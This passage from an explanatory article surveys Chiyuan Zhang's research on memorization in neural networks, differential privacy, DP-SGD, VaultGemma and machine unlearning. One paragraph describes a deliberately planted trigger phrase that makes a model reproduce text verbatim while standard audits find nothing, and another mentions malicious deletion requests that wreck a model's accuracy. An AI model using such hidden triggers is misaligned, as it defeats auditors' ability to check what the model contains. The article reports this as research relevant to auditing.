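As a shortcut, they also trained one network on all the data and then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25. The earlier layers have already placed memorized images close to others of their class, so most of the memorization happens there.

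### What memorized examples are worth

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. So the memorized images contributed more to test accuracy than average, even though they included the mislabelled ones.

In a more precise test on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,015 pairs involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. Removing the roughly 1,000 training images in these pairs reduced accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, averaged over 100 runs. Zhang said in the 2023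 talk that one would have to remove 11,000 random images to reduce accuracy as much.

Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. These images make up 8.88% of the test set, so they account for about 2.4 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Memorizing one odd picture therefore helps with one or two similar test pictures and hardly affects the rest, as the theory predicts.

Some of this benefit comes from a flaw in the data. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. Memorization helps there because the test set contains a close match to the training image. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs usually looked alike without coming from the same series, so the theory doesn't depend on duplicates. But 2.54 points probably overstates how much memorization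 helps on entirely new photographs.

Memorization does not always help. Zhang reported that removing some of the most memorized examples from SVHN, a set of house-number images, slightly improved accuracy. One would expect this in a dataset where a larger share of the unusual examples are errors.

The theory implies that a network relies more on memorization to correctly classify members of groups that are rare in its training data. Feldman and Zhang concluded that techniques that limit memorization, possibly including methods for shrinking a model, will reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups.

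Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu later strengthened the theory in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025). They developed a general method for proving how much a learner must memorize beyond what the task itself requires, using inequalities that limit how much information remains after a noisy step. For several simple two-class problems, they proved that any accurate learning algorithm must retain a lot of information about its training data when examples are scarce, and less as the number of examples grows.

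### Verbatim memorization in language models

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. This allows another kind of memorization, in which the model reproduces a training text word for word. Zhang studied it with Carlini, Daphne Ippolito, Katherine Lee, Matthew Jagielski and Florian Tramèr.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a training text and checked whether the continuation matched anything in the training set. They found that verbatim memorization increases with the size of the model, the number of times a text occurs in the training data, and the length of the prompt. All three relationships are log-linear, so each tenfold increase in any of these quantities adds roughly the same amount of memorization. The pattern was less consistent across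 different families of models.

A larger model also writes better English, so it might match the original text by guessing well. To test this, the researchers gave the same prompts to control models of increasing size that had trained on different data. The control models' match rate did not rise significantly with size, so most of the increase in the main models came from memorization rather than better guessing.

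Any such measurement is also a lower bound, because a model that fails to complete a text from a short prompt may reproduce all of it from a longer one.

Developers want large models and can't control what users type, so Zhang considered repetition in the training data the easiest of the three factors to change. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) built two tools for finding repeated text. In C4, a large collection of web pages, one 61-word sentence occurred more than 60,000 times. Models trained on standard data sets copied over 1% of their unprompted output verbatim from the training data. After deduplication, they produced memorized text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Deduplication also made evaluations more accurate, because more than 4% of the validation text in standard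 data sets overlapped with the training text.

Developers can also block any output that exactly matches a training text. Zhang and several of the same colleagues found that this still lets near-copies through.

### Why duplicated text gets a low memorization score

Verbatim tests mostly catch text that occurs many times, such as licences, advertisements and famous passages, but a private detail may occur only once. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applied the memorization score to documents to find memorization of rare text, and called it counterfactual memorization. It is the average share of a document's tokens that models trained on it predict correctly, minus the average share for models not trained on it.

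Their motivation came from psychology, which distinguishes semantic memory of general facts from episodic memory of particular events. A useful model should learn that Paris is in France but doesn't need to memorize one person's Social Security number. Removing one of the many documents that mention Paris has no effect on what the model learns, while removing the only document that contains the number has a large effect.

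For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. The highest-scoring documents were mostly odd text that a model can hardly predict from anything else, such as recipes, multilingual pages and a press release entirely in capitals (0.65). News reports of particular events scored lower, with one about a suspended student in Texas at around 0.28. An automatically generated notice about stock options scored only 0.04 because the collection held many others with the same wording.

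This is why duplicated text has high verbatim memorization but a low memorization score. Suppose a document has ten other near-copies in the collection. A model trained on a random quarter of the data that excludes the document has a 94% chance of having seen at least one of the copies (1 − 0.75¹⁰). It then predicts the text almost as well as a model that did train on the document, so the score is low. Among about 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39.

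So a low score does not mean that a text is safe. If someone's phone number has spread to fifty websites, each page's score may be close to zero even though the model readily reproduces the number, because the score measures only what depends on one particular document. The verbatim test instead measures what the model outputs.

Influence scores also linked predictions to their sources. Two copies of a news report, whose web addresses differed only in "http" and "https", had an influence of 0.38. Two websites' versions of an Associated Press story about Pope Benedict had an influence of 0.12. Documents with memorization scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence, probably because many were low-quality text that would not help predict another document.

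The models had only about 112 million parameters and made 60 passes through their data, far more than large models usually make. Zhang and his coauthors warned that larger models might show influence between texts that share a meaning but no wording. Testing that with their method would require training hundreds of large models, which Zhang said in 2023 was not really feasible.

### Newer measurements

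Some recent papers propose more direct or more efficient measures of memorization. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) treats memorization as storage and estimates a model's capacity in bits. Its predictions of total memorization for texts of different lengths were off by 1.7% on average. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates Zhang's definition and proposes a more efficient way to tell memorization from generalization.

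Zhang returned to his chatbot question with logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned already trained language models by training them further on such puzzles. The models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly but struggled with slightly altered versions, a clear sign of memorization. Yet the same fine-tuning consistently made them better at new puzzles. A model that has memorized its training problems may also have learned to reason about them, and a high score on familiar problems doesn't show which ability it used.

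Other researchers have found memorization easier to detect than it once was. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize whether a text had been in a model's fine-tuning data. It learned only from transformers, the usual design for language models, but also worked on three other designs. Its AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 on those designs and 0.91 on new transformers; guessing would score 0.5. The researchers concluded that the signature of memorization comes from the standard training objective rather than from any one design. The classifier needs the model's full output scores and a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, so the result does not carry over to the original training data, on which earlier methods had done little better than chance.

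In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) proved that the two measures can disagree. A model can have a high memorization score for a text that nobody can extract from it, and another model can reproduce a text in full although all the usual scores are zero. Those scores depend only on how well the model predicts each word of the text from the words before it, so they miss a model that outputs the text only after a trigger phrase. In a test on models with more than a billion parameters, one prompt recovered a text verbatim after standard audits had found nothing. Someone who controls the training has to build in such a trigger deliberately, so the result matters most for checking developers who have a reason to hide what their models contain.

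## Privacy and unlearning research at Google Research

Google Brain was a team within Google Research until April 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Zhang's later papers list him under Google Research rather than Google DeepMind. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) lists all seven authors, including Zhang, under Google Research. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists some of its twelve authors under Google DeepMind and the others, including Zhang, under Google Research.

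By then privacy had become his main subject. According to dblp, his first paper with Badih Ghazi, Ravi Kumar and Pasin Manurangsi came out in February 2021. Pritish Kamath began co-authoring the group's papers in 2022, and Yangsibo Huang in 2023. Zhang's 2025 papers include several on private training, one on how to study people's use of AI without exposing individual users, and one on memorization in models that handle both images and text. A few, such as *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), are on other subjects.

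### What differential privacy promises

The memorization studies measured what trained models had already absorbed. Differential privacy instead limits in advance how much a model can depend on any one record. Take a randomized training method $A$ and two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record. The method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes $E$,

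$$\Pr[A(D)\in E]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in E]+\delta$$

An outcome might be a model that completes "Ana's phone number is" correctly. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, including Ana's record can make that outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. The limit rises to about 7.4 times with $\varepsilon=2$ and about 22,000 times with $\varepsilon=10$, which is almost no guarantee. The other number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for exceptions. McKenna and colleagues set it to one in a hundred million.

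$\varepsilon$ also limits what an attacker can learn. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana's record was in the training data, studying the finished model can make them at most 52% sure when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 88% sure when $\varepsilon=2$, ignoring $\delta$.

The guarantee also limits the memorization score from Zhang's earlier work. Che and colleagues proved that the score is at most $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ when $\delta$ is zero, and that some training methods reach this limit. The limit is 0.05 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ but 0.76 for $\varepsilon=2$, so a model with a guarantee that seems reasonable could, in the worst case, still memorize some examples strongly.

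### Protecting only the label

The 2021 paper with Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi was about label differential privacy, which protects the label of each example and treats the rest as known. This suits advertising, where a company may already know which advert it showed on which page, but whether the person clicked is sensitive.

Randomized response, an old survey technique, gives this protection. Each person reports the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. A reported click is then three times as likely from someone who clicked as from someone who didn't, so $\varepsilon=\ln 3\approx 1.1$. If 100 of 1,000 people clicked, about 75 of them report a click, and so do about 225 of the other 900. From the 300 reported clicks, an analyst can estimate that about 100 people clicked without knowing who did.

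Randomized response adds more noise as the number of possible labels grows. At $\varepsilon=1$, it keeps the true label 73% of the time with two labels but only 23% of the time with ten. Zhang and his co-authors therefore trained in stages. A model trained on one part of the data predicts which labels are plausible for the next part, and randomized response then chooses among those few. This gives less noisy labels for the same $\varepsilon$ if the true label is usually among them.

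Privacy protection for text has to be narrowed differently, because sensitive information can appear anywhere in it. *Just Fine-tune Twice* (Shi, Shea and colleagues, 2022), which Zhang co-wrote, describes a method that protects only the tokens that a chosen rule marks as sensitive. The method first fine-tunes a language model on text with those tokens blacked out, then fine-tunes it again on the original text with a private training method. The paper also presents ways to handle sensitive tokens that the rule misses.

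### DP-SGD step by step

To protect whole examples, researchers mostly use DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It changes ordinary stochastic gradient descent in two places, by clipping and by adding noise. Each update goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient for each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient $g$ to a maximum length $C$, by multiplying it by $\min\{1,\,C/\lVert g\rVert\}$. If $C=1$, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
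4. Add the clipped gradients together, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and use the result to update the parameters.

Clipping prevents any example from moving the sum by more than $C$, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. Each update still reveals a little, so a program called a privacy accountant calculates the total $\varepsilon$ for the training run.

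Private training needs huge batches because of step 5. The noise does not grow with the batch, so dividing by 10,000 examples instead of 100 makes the noise in the average a hundred times smaller. McKenna and colleagues call this remaining noise the noise-batch ratio.

### Shuffled data and overstated guarantees

The random draw in step 1 is part of the protection, since an attacker who doesn't know which batch contained Ana's record has a harder time finding its effect. The usual calculation assumes Poisson sampling, in which every example independently has the same small chance of entering each batch. Most real programs instead shuffle the data once per pass and cut it into equal batches, because Poisson batches vary in size, while hardware such as Google's TPU chips requires fixed sizes, and because picking examples at random from a dataset too big for memory is slow. Abadi and colleagues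 also shuffled for efficiency and assumed independent draws to simplify the analysis.

Chua and colleagues showed that the difference can be large. They considered 10,000 updates in one pass over the data, with $\delta=10^{-6}$.

| Noise $\sigma$ | $\varepsilon$ with Poisson sampling | $\varepsilon$ with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

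At the lower noise level, a developer who shuffled the data but used the Poisson calculation would report that one record can change a probability by a factor of about 7, when the true worst case is a factor of nearly 60,000. Shuffling gave almost no more privacy than going through the data in a fixed order, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 10.997.

Equal batch sizes are part of the reason. If each batch holds exactly 100 examples, an attacker who knows every record except Ana's can check whether the other records fill all 100 places in a batch or leave one for her. With Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary, so the attacker can't learn anything about where she is from the other records.

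These figures come from a deliberately unfavourable case, and real gradients may reveal much less. The comparison also reverses for large enough $\varepsilon$, where shuffling has the smaller $\delta$. But a differential privacy guarantee is supposed to hold in the worst case, so a developer who shuffles can't quote the Poisson figure. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), a study of the actual leakage, also reports that state-of-the-art implementations often shuffle but quote the Poisson figure.

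In *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024), the same seven researchers addressed the practical obstacle. Their truncated Poisson sampling draws a Poisson batch, then pads or cuts it to a fixed size for the hardware. This corrects the privacy accounting, but privacy still reduces accuracy. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) derives worst-case limits on combining privacy with accuracy under shuffling, which also apply to Poisson sampling up to constant factors.

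### Scaling laws for private training

Developers of ordinary language models use scaling laws to decide how to divide their computing budget between a bigger model and more training. McKenna and colleagues worked out such laws for private training, where large batches also take up part of the budget.

They trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and at 18 noise levels. Training a separate model for every combination of $\varepsilon$, batch size and dataset size would have taken far too much computation, so they kept the batch at 1,024 examples, measured how the loss depended on the noise-batch ratio, and calculated which other settings would produce the same ratio.

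The best private model is typically at most a tenth the size of the best ordinary one. With $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. It also trains on far more text for its size. A common rule for ordinary models is 20 tokens per parameter, while for $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 10 a good ratio is usually between 1,000 and 100,000.

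With data from 100 million people and $\varepsilon=1$, more computing power barely improves the loss beyond about $10^{20}$ operations, unless the developer collects more data or accepts a weaker privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, with $\varepsilon$ around 10. For both results, they assume that each person contributes a single sequence of text.

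### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy throughout pretraining. Zhang was one of the tech leads. According to *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), it was the largest openly available model of its kind. Many earlier projects had applied differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which does not protect people whose data was used in pretraining.

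The team trained on the 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text that Google had used for Gemma 2, and chose the settings with updated scaling laws. Each of the 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of roughly 53 trillion tokens. This is four passes through the data, or about 53,000 tokens per parameter. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction. Truncated Poisson sampling worked well at this scale, with padding making up less than 2% of each batch.

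VaultGemma's guarantee of $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person or document. The team packed short documents together and split long ones, and a single document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, with each copy counting separately. For text that fills seven sequences, the simplest bound multiplies $\varepsilon$ by seven, which gives 14 and a factor $e^{14}$ of more than a million. Che and colleagues proved that this multiplication overstates how much a model can memorize from repeated copies, but the protection still weakens with every copy, so a phone number on fifty websites gets much less protection than $\varepsilon\le 2$ suggests.

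The team therefore tested for memorization directly. They took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They found no exact matches and no near matches, which they defined as differing by at most 10%. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced a detectable amount of its training data. Longer prompts might still lead the model to reproduce memorized text, as Zhang's work on verbatim memorization suggests, but the contrast with the other models is strong evidence that the method works in practice.

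This also caused a large loss of ability. This table gives the percent accuracy in answering grade-school science questions (ARC-E), choosing the most likely continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and answering factual questions (TriviaQA).

| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.78 | 39.09 | 11.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.34 | 61.04 | 39.75 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.10 | 47.91 | 6.00 |

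The team described VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. That is fair for the science questions but generous for HellaSwag, where VaultGemma scores almost nine points below GPT-2, a 2019 model. The drop on factual questions fits Feldman and Zhang's earlier conclusion that limiting memorization does the most harm on rare cases.

### Private models and false facts

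A model that has not learned a fact could in principle leave it out. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models tend to make something up instead. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles, used another model to split the results into single claims, and checked each claim against the real article. These are the percentages of claims that the real article supported:

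| Model | AI topics | Science topics | Random older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

The most striking result is on the science articles, where VaultGemma and GPT-2 did about equally well. Those articles all appeared after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 could not have. Privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and the other Gemma models, because Gemma 3 is the same size but was trained on different data, and Gemma 2 was trained on the same data but has twice as many parameters.

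A second experiment avoids this problem by fine-tuning one model, GPT-J, with and without privacy. On the AI topics, it scored 37.7% without privacy, 33.8% with $\varepsilon=16$ and 31.6% with $\varepsilon=8$. Before fine-tuning on these articles, it had scored 32.9%. The differences are small, and the one for $\varepsilon=16$ was not statistically significant. Human reviewers also judged more of the private model's claims to be unsupported. Fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J already knew, so privacy harmed its learning of new facts.

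Ramesh and colleagues plausibly suggest that the noise in DP-SGD spreads the model's predicted probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data. With $\varepsilon=30$, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, for the model to learn it. With $\varepsilon$ of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts.

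Those thresholds probably don't apply to large training runs. VaultGemma has a much stricter $\varepsilon$ of 2 and still answered more factual questions correctly than GPT-2. Its very large batches, which reduce the effect of the noise, are a likely reason. For a hospital fine-tuning a model on a modest number of patient records, though, the small experiments may be a better guide.

### Unlearning

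Differential privacy has to be in place before training starts. Unlearning handles requests that come afterwards, such as an author asking for a book to be removed. Developers can retrain the model without the book, but retraining a large model takes a great deal of computation, so researchers look for methods that need less and give nearly the same result.

Checking whether a cheap method has worked is difficult. *MUSE*, a 2024 benchmark by Weijia Shi, Jaechan Lee and colleagues, including Huang and Zhang, set six requirements:

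- The model no longer reproduces the removed text word for word.
- It can no longer answer questions about what the text said.
- Nobody can tell from the model that the text was ever in its training data.
- It keeps its abilities on everything else.
- The method still works when there is a lot to remove.
- It still works when requests arrive one after another.

Unlearning that goes too far can easily fail the third requirement. A model that was not trained on a novel can still predict its sentences moderately well. If unlearning makes the model assign those sentences an extremely low probability, an observer can tell that somebody removed them.

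Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models with seven billion parameters, using Harry Potter books and news articles. Most methods reduced word-for-word copying and knowledge of the content, to varying degrees. Only one avoided serious leakage about what had been in the training data. The methods also often damaged the models' other abilities, and they worked poorly for large removals and repeated requests.

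A model that passes such tests may still retain the text. Che and colleagues point to experiments in which light fine-tuning on loosely related public material brought back supposedly forgotten passages. They argue that "forgotten" has a definite meaning only relative to a particular measure, which is a good reason for a benchmark to use several. In the 2024 paper *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Zhang and their co-authors showed that malicious deletion requests can destroy a model's accuracy.

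### Reasoning or recall

Zhang's group also studied memorization in tests of reasoning, where privacy is not at stake. In the logic-puzzle study, Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuned models memorized their training puzzles but also became better at new ones. To check whether this improvement reflected real reasoning, they tested whether skill carried over between easy and hard puzzles, examined the models' internal activity, and fine-tuned models on wrong answers. They concluded that reasoning skills develop alongside memorization. Their results came from two kinds of puzzle, those about truth-tellers and liars and "zebra" puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house.

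*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Kaixuan Huang, Jiacheng Guo and colleagues, applied a similar idea to competition mathematics. The researchers took 279 of the hardest problems from a widely used collection and made two altered versions of each: a simple one that the original method still solves, and a hard one in which a small change in wording makes that method fail.

The standard method for finding the smallest value of $x^2-4x$ gives −4, at $x=2$. If $x$ must be at least 3, the answer becomes −3. A model that still answers −4 has applied a familiar method without checking that it fits. This differs from copying a stored answer, because the model may have done the algebra correctly.

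OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, scored about 16 percentage points lower on the hard versions. Current models are far better at mathematics, so the size of that drop is out of date.
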